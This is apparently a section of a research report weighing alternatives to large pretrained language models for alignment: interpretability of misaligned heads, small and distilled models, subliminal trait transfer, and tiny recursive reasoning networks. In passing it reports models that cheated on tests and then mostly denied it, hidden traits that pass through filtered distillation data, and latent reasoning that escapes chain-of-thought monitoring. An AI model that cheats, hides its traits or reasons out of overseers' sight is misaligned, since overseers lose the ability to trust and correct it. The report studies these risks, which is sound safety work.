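Interpretability could make up for incomplete written reasoning if researchers could read a model's plans directly from its internal numbers, but they can't yet do this reliably. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that practical tools for overseeing agents would require further research breakthroughs. Researchers have no agreed measure of how much of a large model they understand, but individual studies give some idea.

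The most encouraging evidence comes from small networks trained on simple worlds. In 2022, researchers trained an early kind of GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found that the model represented the board in its internal activity and used this representation to play, according to Transformer.

The explanations are partial for behaviour that matters to safety. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads in each of their three misaligned models by how much they contributed to the bad answers, and picked the top five. Three of the five were the same in all three models, whereas lists drawn at random would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries. They then replaced the output of the five heads with what the original, well-behaved model would have produced.

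| Training topic | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the five chosen heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The five heads accounted for about three-quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports models, but only about two-fifths in the medical one. This is impressive for such a small part of the network, but the test used nine prompts on a 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for, whereas someone auditing a new model has to find problems that nobody has described yet.

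Predictions of how a model will behave after fine-tuning are also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues used only the network's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions would draw bad answers afterward, and they could explain 20% to 50% of the variation. That might help a developer decide which questions to test first, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

A reply to the LessWrong essay calls neural networks "unusually opaque" and points out that older AI systems, built from hand-written rules, were much easier to analyse. This objection also applies to almost every alternative that is a neural network, unless its designers have rebuilt the network to be readable.

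### Would the research carry over?

If developers abandoned language models, they might lose years of alignment research. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from 2023, argues that most of that research would be of little use anyway. It holds that the AI systems worth fearing would pursue goals as people do and could plot in secret. Language models did not seem to work that way, so their good behaviour was little evidence of how such systems would behave. The essay also argues that the same limits make language models both less capable and less dangerous, so a researcher who removed those limits to make the models more capable would also make them more dangerous, perhaps without noticing.

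Part of this argument now looks wrong. The essay predicted that language models would never do anything very interesting, however large they became, but they now solve research-level mathematics problems. It also described them as basically safe at any size, yet the models that the UK institute tested cheated and mostly denied it. The claim that ability and danger grow together has held up better. But if language models are already becoming the kind of system the essay warned about, experiments on them are more relevant than it suggested.

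A long reply to the essay makes a more moderate case. Its author thinks current systems probably share some important algorithms with the human brain, so they do provide relevant evidence. But developers have not yet had to align a system that pursues complex goals in situations they can't simulate, where one mistake could be catastrophic. Success with today's models would not show that aligning such a system is easy, whatever kind of AI it is.

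How well a method transfers depends on what it needs from the system.

| Method | What it needs | Use with another kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Only the system's inputs and outputs | Researchers can run many of them with little change |
| Planting a flaw and trying to find it | A way to train the system | Researchers can repeat the experiments |
| Sparse decomposition | A network that uses a small part of its knowledge at a time | It will probably work on other neural networks |
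| Choosing the pretraining text | A system that learns from a body of text | It is no help with a system that learns only from experience |
| Reading the chain of thought | Reasoning written in words | It fails if the system reasons without words |

Behavioural tests are the easiest to reuse, but the same score may mean something different. A language model that picks the aligned option in a quiz has probably read about similar dilemmas. An agent that learned without text couldn't take the quiz, so researchers would have to turn each question into a situation and watch what the agent did. They would then need to check again whether behaviour in the test predicted behaviour in use.

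Sparse decomposition rewrites the thousands of numbers in one layer of a network as a combination of a few patterns from a long learned list. Researchers interpret each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it. The procedure doesn't require a transformer or text. There is reason to expect that only a few patterns will be active at a time in a general system, because it will rarely need everything it knows at once. Paulo and colleagues' experiments on recurrent models, in which other interpretability tools mostly kept working, are also mildly encouraging. But those models had learned from text, so they are weak evidence about networks that learn from video or from their own actions.

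Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest loss if developers move to architectures that don't reason in words. It lets overseers see an intention before it becomes an action, which behavioural tests can't do. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers should weigh this loss before adopting a new architecture, and that hybrids might keep some of the reasoning in words.

Language models could also help to align their successors directly. They can already review another system's actions, and *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* predicts that they will help with alignment research as they approach human ability. A reviewer that reads only actions can be used even if the other system doesn't think in words. But the reviewer has to be trustworthy, so developers who moved to a different kind of AI would still have reason to keep improving language models' alignment.

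## Small language models

A small language model is one that people can run on their own computers. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) puts the limit at about 10 billion parameters, and by late 2026 some models of about 30 billion would also run on a laptop. Small models use the same kinds of layers, training data and chips as large ones, so they depart only from the preference for one very big network. They would be an alternative to large-scale pretraining if they could match large models' abilities and developers could build them without using large models. Their supporters expect them to be easier to inspect and control.

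### How a large model teaches a small one

Many small models learn by distillation, in which a small network, the student, trains on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the developer collects the teacher's answers to a set of prompts and trains the student to predict those answers token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. DeepSeek made a series of small reasoning models this way, with its large model R1 as the teacher.

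The teacher's written answer shows only the tokens it happened to choose. A student learns more from each position if it also receives the probability the teacher gave to every other token. The loss then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

loss = Σ p_T(v) × ln[p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the two networks give every token the same probability. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The capital of Australia is".

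| Next token | Teacher | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss | | 0.208 | 0.027 |

The student learns that Canberra is the best answer. It also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne, which it could not have learned from the word "Canberra" alone.

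*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a newer variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position, so training corrects the student's own mistakes. It also swaps the two networks' roles in the formula, which makes the loss largest where the student assigns high probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. Every version requires someone to pay for the teacher first.

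### The same ability in fewer parameters

Small models also improve because developers find better data and training methods. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained reference models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters and used them, along with larger public models, to fit a curve that predicts a model's test scores from its size. For any other model, they could then read off the effective size, which is how large a reference model would have to be to score as well. They define capability density as

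density = effective size / actual size

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 public base models, the highest density grew exponentially:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

Density grew at a rate A of about 0.007 per day, so it doubled every ln(2)/0.007 = 99 days, or about 3.3 months. At that rate, a score that takes 70 billion parameters today would take between 5 and 6 billion a year from now. For example, four months after the release of Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched it.

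Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the tests, and they used five public ones. Some of the researchers also work for ModelBest, which develops small models. The curve is also based on a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so any model trained on more data looks denser. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by August 2025, developers of recent open models were using about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Part of the rise in density therefore comes from training on more data per parameter. Training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about $1 million at the rental price used earlier. That is cheap for a company, but it still involves pretraining on an enormous body of text.

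Factual knowledge does not seem to compress the same way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 100 open-weight models on 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum opened. If facts followed the densing law, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

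Information theory gives a reason for this. Networks store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 2 to 4 gigabytes of it. Storing a founding year that has 500 plausible values takes log2(500), or about 9 bits, whatever the training method. By contrast, one compact procedure covers every case of a skill such as long division.

### Chasing a moving frontier

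The densing law describes how fast a fixed level of ability gets smaller. It does not imply that small models match the best models of their own time, although people often run the two claims together. If large and small models are equally dense, the law predicts a constant delay:

delay in months = 3.3 × log2(size of large model / size of small model)

A model with 10 billion parameters would trail one with 1 trillion by about 22 months, and a model with 30 billion would trail it by about 17. Small models would improve rapidly every year but never catch up. If the largest models doubled in size while small ones stayed the same, the lag would grow by 3.3 months.

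Epoch AI measured the delay in August 2025 and found that models running on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This delay, Epoch's most recent figure for such hardware, is shorter than the formula predicts, perhaps because the largest models are less dense. But Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the delay in real-world use may be longer. Epoch's scores for one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, illustrate both claims.

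| Model | Release | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, distilled, 8 billion parameters | May 2025 | 61% |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 83% |

DeepSeek's small model matched a leading model that was seven months old, but it was 22 points behind one released six weeks before it.

The delay for open-weight models of any size is shorter. Epoch AI put it at four months in May 2026. In December, Raschka calculated a delay of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the 93-day figure does not apply to models that run on a laptop.

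Recent scores suggest a wide gap. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines many tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and office work into an Intelligence Index. The table draws on three of the firm's articles from late 2026: *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model...*, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* and *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index*. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the firm's November page on that model.

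| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | 11 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 33 billion | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | not disclosed | not disclosed | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 65 |

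MiniCPM5-15B outscores every open-weight model with fewer total parameters, so every open model under 10 billion parameters scores below 11, less than a sixth of the leading model's score.

Easier tests can hide such a gap, because scores bunch together when strong and weak models all get the easy questions right. In August, Willison (2026) called Qwen3.8 27B "truly astonishing" because it scored 52 on an older version of the same index, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. Qwen scores 20 on the current version, which is much harder.

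### Facts, long tasks and cost

Small models are clearly weak at recalling facts. On Artificial Analysis's test of obscure knowledge, Qwen3.8 27B answered 17% of questions correctly and Nanbeige4.3-33B answered 12%. Nanbeige declined to answer 71% of the questions, which is better than inventing answers. This weakness is fairly easy to work around, because a model can look facts up. Belcak and colleagues cite DeepMind's RETRO, which has 7.5 billion parameters but, by searching a large database, predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

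Looking things up helps less with long tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models work through a computer's command line, Nanbeige scored 30% and Qwen 6%. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal when one mistake can ruin the result. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 60 steps without an error 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time.

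Small models aren't always cheaper, either. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B cost $3.53 and took 38 minutes per task in the index, partly because it wrote about 110,000 tokens for each one. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.15 per task and scored higher. These are the prices providers charge, so someone who already owns a suitable computer might pay less to run Qwen at home.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while much of the progress at the frontier has required more expensive models.

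### Small models inside agents

A small model that is less capable than frontier models may still be good enough for part of a job. An agent may call a language model dozens of times for one task, and many of these calls are routine, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format. Belcak and colleagues estimated how many of the calls in three open-source agents specialised small models could handle.

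| Agent | Purpose | Calls a small model could handle |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates programs through the screen | 70% |

They estimated these figures by judging what each agent uses its model for, and did not test them by actually replacing any calls. They work for Nvidia, and the paper promotes several of the company's small models and software products. Nvidia also sells chips for large models, so it profits from greater use of either kind of model.

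Belcak and colleagues say running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. If a small model handles 60 of an agent's 100 calls at a twentieth of the price, the total cost falls by 57%. But they concede that a specialised model may sit idle much of the time, while a provider can keep one large model busy with many customers' requests. GPT-6 Luna's low price suggests this advantage can be large.

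Switching to small models is simple for a firm that already runs an agent. The firm records the large model's calls and answers, removes private data, and groups similar calls. It then fine-tunes a small model for each group, usually needing only 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning takes a few GPU-hours, and the firm keeps the savings even if no one else switches.

Belcak and colleagues blame the slow uptake of small models on heavy investment in central data centres, tests designed for general models, and a lack of publicity. Those would be signs of lock-in. However, if a large model is cheaper and better for a task, people have enough reason to keep using it even without lock-in.

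The switch also leaves large-scale pretraining in place, because the small model is trained on a large model's answers and the large model still handles the difficult calls. Developers can pretrain small models without a teacher, as they did for many of the models in the densing study. But much of small models' improvement in reasoning comes from distillation, and without new large models there would eventually be no better teachers to distill from. Xiao and colleagues found that density grew 50% faster after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with small models benefiting from the investment that large ones attract.

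### Inspection and scope

Small models make alignment experiments cheaper. Training each of O'Brien and colleagues' models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens would cost about $32,000 in computing at the same rental price. A university group can afford to train several models of this size that differ in one respect and compare them, but could not afford to do the same with frontier models.

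The resulting model is still difficult to understand. A network with 3 billion parameters is far too large to read weight by weight, and Haseeb and Tahir could only partly explain why models of that size gave bad answers. Each measurement takes less compute on a small network, but the network's internal numbers are no more meaningful.

Small networks might have to write down more of their reasoning. By Korbak and colleagues' argument, a 60-layer network has to pass its work on the 600-step problem through written text at least 9 times, and a 30-layer network would have to do so at least 19 times. Designers can remove this advantage by running some layers more than once. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs 12 of them three times for each token, so it does as many steps between tokens as a 48-layer network. Artificial Analysis notes that this adds computation without adding any output for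 people to read.

Supporters also say that a small model can be given a narrower job. A model that only sorts invoices into ten categories is easy to check, particularly if the surrounding program rejects any other output. But that program would restrict a large model equally well. Fine-tuning a small model for one task also doesn't reliably confine it to that task. Small models fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice gave harmful answers on other subjects.

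### Missing knowledge and uncontrolled copies

Small models hold fewer facts, so they may lack some of the details needed to build a weapon. This is a weak safeguard, because small models lose facts that are rare in their training text, whether or not those facts are dangerous, and a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt. Filtering the training data removes dangerous material deliberately and works for models of any size.

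Dangerous skills are a bigger problem, since skills do compress. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes supplied the facts, so the model needed only the skill. Epoch places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If models that run on a gaming graphics card trail those closed models by at most a year, as they did on general tests, they could do the same work about six months after GLM-5.3.

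Developers have little control over a small open model after release. At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, in a file anyone can copy. The developer can't withdraw the copies, correct a flaw in them or watch for misuse, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute, and it can remove the model's safety training as well as specialise it.

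Small models would also be harder for regulators to track. Training Llama 3 8B took about a fourteenth of the compute above which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Large open-weight models share most of these problems, but fewer people own the hardware to run them.

### Traits that pass through distillation

A student can learn more from its teacher than the developer intended. The misaligned model that passed on its behaviour through lists of numbers did so by subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with a teacher instructed to love a certain animal. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of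 the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction, but when they asked for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. With wolves as the favourite, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

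The effect also depended on the prompt. One student was trained with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given that instruction again, and in 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. This makes the effect less reliable for an attacker, but a safety test that uses a different prompt could also miss an inherited trait.

Tang and colleagues found the effect even when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small model, so LoRA alone can't explain it. Earlier results had suggested that the teacher and student have to be the same model, and they tested this too. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

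| How the student differs from the teacher | Students that favoured the animal more than every control did | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass from a large model to a small one, but the effect is usually weak. The largest increase between models of different sizes was 44.8 points, so a developer can't rule out a strong effect in a particular case. The risk is greater when the student's starting weights come from the teacher, which *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes as a common way to improve distillation.

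Checking the training data offers little protection. Tang and colleagues built new lists by drawing numbers at random, matching only how often the biased teacher had used each number. In Pythia models, these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, even though no individual list contained a message that a filter could find. In OLMo models, they produced 5% to 36%.

Looking inside the networks may work better. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect mainly to a single pattern that the bias adds to the teacher's internal numbers. Removing that pattern while the teacher generates its data largely prevents the transfer, but the developer has to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) addresses that problem by having one teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks and fine-tuning a copy of the student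 on each. Each task changes the students' weights differently, so any change they share may come from a hidden trait.

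## Tiny recursive networks trained from scratch

Unlike distilled small models, which owe much of their ability to a large teacher, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) had no teacher and no pretraining. After training on 1,000 Sudokus, a version with 5 million parameters solved 87% of a test set of extremely hard ones. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced TRM as a simplification of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), an earlier network with 27 million parameters. TRM is the strongest evidence that some hard reasoning needs neither scale nor broad training data. But it does all of this reasoning in internal numbers, so overseers have no chain of thought to read.

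### How it solves a Sudoku

TRM represents each cell of a puzzle as a list of 512 numbers and keeps three sets of these lists. The puzzle itself, x, never changes. The current answer is y, and z is a hidden state that holds the network's working. A single network f, with only two layers, does all the updating:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

One network can do both jobs because only the first sum includes x. These seven applications of f make up the inner loop. TRM runs the inner loop three times in each improvement step, and an outer loop repeats that step up to 16 times. Each step takes the puzzle through 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, so 16 steps use 672 layers, although the network stores weights for only two.

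The table traces a four-by-four Sudoku, in which every row, column and two-by-two block must contain the digits 1 to 4. The puzzle and the intermediate answers are invented.

| | Puzzle | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | · 2 · · | 4 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 · · · | 3 1 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| Row 3 | · · 4 · | 1 1 4 3 | 1 1 4 3 | 2 1 4 3 |
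| Row 4 | · · 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |

The starting values of y and z are the same for every puzzle. The first improvement step produces a full board with two 4s in the top row. In the second step, the network updates z from the clues and the faulty board, so it can respond to the conflict. The third step removes the remaining mistake, the extra 1 in the third row.

During training, a program compares the board with the correct solution after every improvement step and adjusts the weights immediately. The next step continues from the latest y and z. Researchers call this method deep supervision. If the network gives the correct digit in the top left corner, 1, a probability of 0.2 after one step and 0.9 after the next, the loss for that cell falls from 1.61 to 0.11. The program traces each error back only through the last inner loop, which has 14 layers, because tracing it through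 all 672 layers would take far more memory. A separate output estimates whether the whole board is right. In training, TRM moves on to another puzzle when this estimate is favourable, but in tests it always takes 16 steps.

### The tests and the training data

The Sudoku test, Sudoku-Extreme, has about 423,000 puzzles. For training, Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 shuffled copies of each of 1,000 puzzles, using changes that keep to the rules of Sudoku, such as swapping two digits throughout. The network can learn from these copies, called augmentations, that the digits are interchangeable. TRM therefore learned from a million examples, and some of the knowledge in those examples came from people.

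The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each task gives a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The test-taker works out the rule and has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and the only prior knowledge needed is what small children know about objects, shapes and counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has more complex rules, but at least two members of the public solved each task.

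TRM trains on the example pairs of the test tasks, though never on the grids it will have to solve, whereas a language model receives the pairs in its prompt and has to infer the rule from them. The training program gives each task its own learned code, which is the only link between the examples and the new grid. It also makes 1,000 copies of each task by rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring the grids, and TRM's final answer is the most common one across the copies. Anyone with a new task would have to train the network again.

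| Test | HRM | TRM | OpenAI's o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | 87.4% | 0% |
| Maze-Hard, finding the shortest path | 74.5% | 85.3% | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 3.0% |

TRM's other scores come from a version with 7 million parameters and attention layers, which solved only 74.7% of the Sudokus. The 5-million-parameter version replaces attention with a simpler layer that works well on small grids. On the larger mazes, that design had 19 million parameters and solved none. At least one language model of the time outscored TRM on both ARC-AGI tests. xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

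CompressARC is an even purer example of reasoning without pretraining, because its 76,000-parameter network trains only on the one puzzle it has to solve. Chollet and colleagues report that it scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card.

### Where the gains come from

Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis in which the ARC Prize team removed parts of HRM to see how much each contributed. Supervising every improvement step, instead of only one, raised HRM's score on ARC-AGI tasks from 19% to 39%. The recursion inside each step added little, since an ordinary network in its place scored 35.7%.

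Recursion helped TRM more than HRM because of a change in training. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudokus when training traced errors through the whole inner loop, but 56.5% when it traced them through only the last two applications of the network, as HRM's training did. A larger network with four layers solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise when they have so few puzzles to learn from, but has no theory of why recursion works so well.

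In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues retrained several of these networks with the same data and scoring. They added an ordinary transformer without recursion and their own improved recursive network, which has 13.6 million parameters.

| Test | Without recursion | TRM | Improved recursive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 18.3% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
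| Maze-Hard | 8.0% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 11.7% |

On Sudokus and mazes, most of the ability comes from recursion. On ARC-AGI-1 the ordinary network gets three-quarters of TRM's score, so much of that score probably comes from training on the example pairs and voting across altered copies. All of the networks are weak on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison also favours recursion in one respect, because TRM, despite its small number of parameters, does about 84 times as much computation over 16 steps as the ordinary network.

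Other papers simplified the design or made it smaller. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merged y and z into one state with a single loop and gained 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1, but only 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) solved 85.4% of the Sudokus with 260,000 parameters. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (De Felice, 2026) solved 99% of them with 16,000 parameters, after ten minutes of training on one GPU. That network has the structure of the puzzle built in, so it has less to learn.

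It is less clear whether these networks learn general procedures. Shakhvalieva and colleagues had them fill in the missing operators in arithmetic expressions. All the training expressions had results between 0 and 101. TRM solved 98.8% of new problems in that range, but only 36.2% of those with results from 102 to 201. The improved network solved 71.2% of the problems with the larger results.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues also tried to train one network on arithmetic, Sudoku, mazes and the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules update a grid. The network learned to solve 28% of the arithmetic problems but no Sudokus or mazes. Training stopped after 300 of 2,000 planned rounds, so a longer run might have done better. For now, each kind of puzzle needs its own network.

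### Beside the frontier

TRM's best results against large models come from Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*. They added random noise to TRM's internal state, ran 100 attempts in parallel and kept the answer the network rated most likely to be correct. This required no retraining and raised TRM's Sudoku-Extreme score to 98.75%. On five kinds of pencil puzzle, it solved 91.2%, while the best single language model solved 34.7% from one prompt. Seven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, together solved 55.1%, counting every puzzle that at least one of them solved. But TRM had trained on these kinds of puzzle, and the language models may not have. The language models also date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

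The order is reversed on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that by late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task, or 54% at $31 per task with added software that refined its answers. The improved recursive network reached 11.7% almost a year later. The comparison is rough because ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks it hasn't published, while TRM's results are for public ones. Frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra are now tested on the newer ARC-AGI-3 instead.

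Recursive networks therefore do best when the rules stay the same and the network can learn them in advance, but people need them least in those cases. A conventional search program solves any ordinary Sudoku almost instantly, and today's language models can write such a program. Chollet and colleagues are more interested in what TRM suggests about general reasoning. They think large models reason well mainly in areas their pretraining covered, and they want methods that separate reasoning from knowledge.

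Switching to a recursive network costs little for a fixed kind of puzzle. Training TRM for ARC-AGI took four GPUs about three days, or roughly $580 at $2 per chip-hour. Small teams have tried many variations within a year, so the remaining weaknesses probably don't come from a lack of research. The main disadvantage is that the design requires someone to collect solved examples and train a new network for every kind of task.

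### From grids to language

Researchers who apply recursion to language have kept the loops but returned to pretraining. Sapient Intelligence trained *HRM-Text-1B*, a 1-billion-parameter model, on structured public datasets. The accompanying paper, *HRM-Text* (2026), describes the token budget as small but says language is still difficult for such designs because it involves larger internal states and broader data. The *Stream Recursion Model (SRM)* (Sorensen, Brock and colleagues, 2026) performs about as well for its size as GPT-2, from 2019.

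*Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that earlier recursive designs can get worse at hard puzzles as they grow, as TRM did with four layers. The paper's own design avoids this, solving 91.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with 27 million parameters. Once trained, language models of the same design, with 140 to 770 million parameters, did as well without loops as a rival looped model did with eight. This suggests that the loops mainly helped them learn.

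Inkling 2 Mini is the most capable looped language model among these examples. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports a score of 48.2% on the programming test DeepSWE, the highest of any open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. But Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion parameters, about 3,700 times as many as TRM.

Part of the difficulty is that using language well requires knowing a great many facts. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a 7-million-parameter network could store at most about 3.5 megabytes of them. Recursion lets a network compute for longer without adding parameters, but it can't supply facts the network never learned.

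### Reasoning that nobody writes down

An ordinary transformer has to write down some of its reasoning when a problem needs more successive steps than it has layers. TRM's loops give it 672 layers of computation before it has to output anything, so it could work through hundreds of steps without writing any of them down. Researchers can decode y into the current board after each improvement step, but this shows only which digits have changed. The intermediate reasoning is held in z, which doesn't decode into a board.

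TRM is small enough for a researcher with one graphics card to record and change any number it computes. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) used this to study TRM's failures in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*. An attention version of TRM solved 59.2% of 1,000 hard Sudokus in the usual 16 steps and 87.5% when allowed 512 steps, so most of the apparent failures were unfinished runs. The internal state usually changed more at the step that solved the puzzle than at any earlier step, then settled. On puzzles that TRM never solved, the state kept changing. An overseer could use this difference to tell whether TRM had finished without understanding how it reached the answer.

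However, Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM sometimes settled on a wrong answer and stayed there. It could also fail on a Sudoku with one empty cell, because it had trained only on very hard puzzles and hadn't learned to leave a nearly finished board alone. Adding easier puzzles to its training fixed this. Ren and Liu concluded that HRM seems to guess until it hits on a solution. Averaged over many puzzles, its error falls smoothly with each step, which looks like gradual reasoning, but on a single puzzle the error often stays level for many steps and then suddenly drops to zero.

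Finding the features that HRM uses has proved harder. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained probes to detect from HRM's internal numbers whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule, and the probes were about 88% accurate. But removing the patterns that the probes had found did no more damage than removing random ones, so the probes had not found what HRM used to solve the puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang then used sparse decomposition to break the internal numbers into features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features.

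This result weakens the hope that small networks will be easy to understand. It is less discouraging for sparse decomposition in general systems, which should need only a little of their knowledge at a time. A Sudoku network may use nearly all of its knowledge on every puzzle, in which case there is no small set of important features to find.

For alignment, a Sudoku network's narrowness matters more than its size. It has no tools and can only fill in a grid, so it has little opportunity to pursue a harmful goal. Its answer is also easy to check, since a program can confirm that the clues are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. An ARC-AGI answer is harder to check because the overseer first has to know the puzzle's rule. An agent that did this much latent reasoning while using tools would be harder still to oversee, because it could form a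 plan without writing any of it down.

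## Systems of specialised parts and formal checkers

A Sudoku network is easy to oversee because it has one small job and a program can check its answers. Many researchers want far more capable systems to have the same advantages, but they call very different designs "modular". Eric Drexler's AI services are separate systems that each do a limited task. FlexOlmo is a single network whose parts people can add or remove. In machine-checked mathematics, one system writes a proof and an independent program checks it.

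### Services instead of one agent

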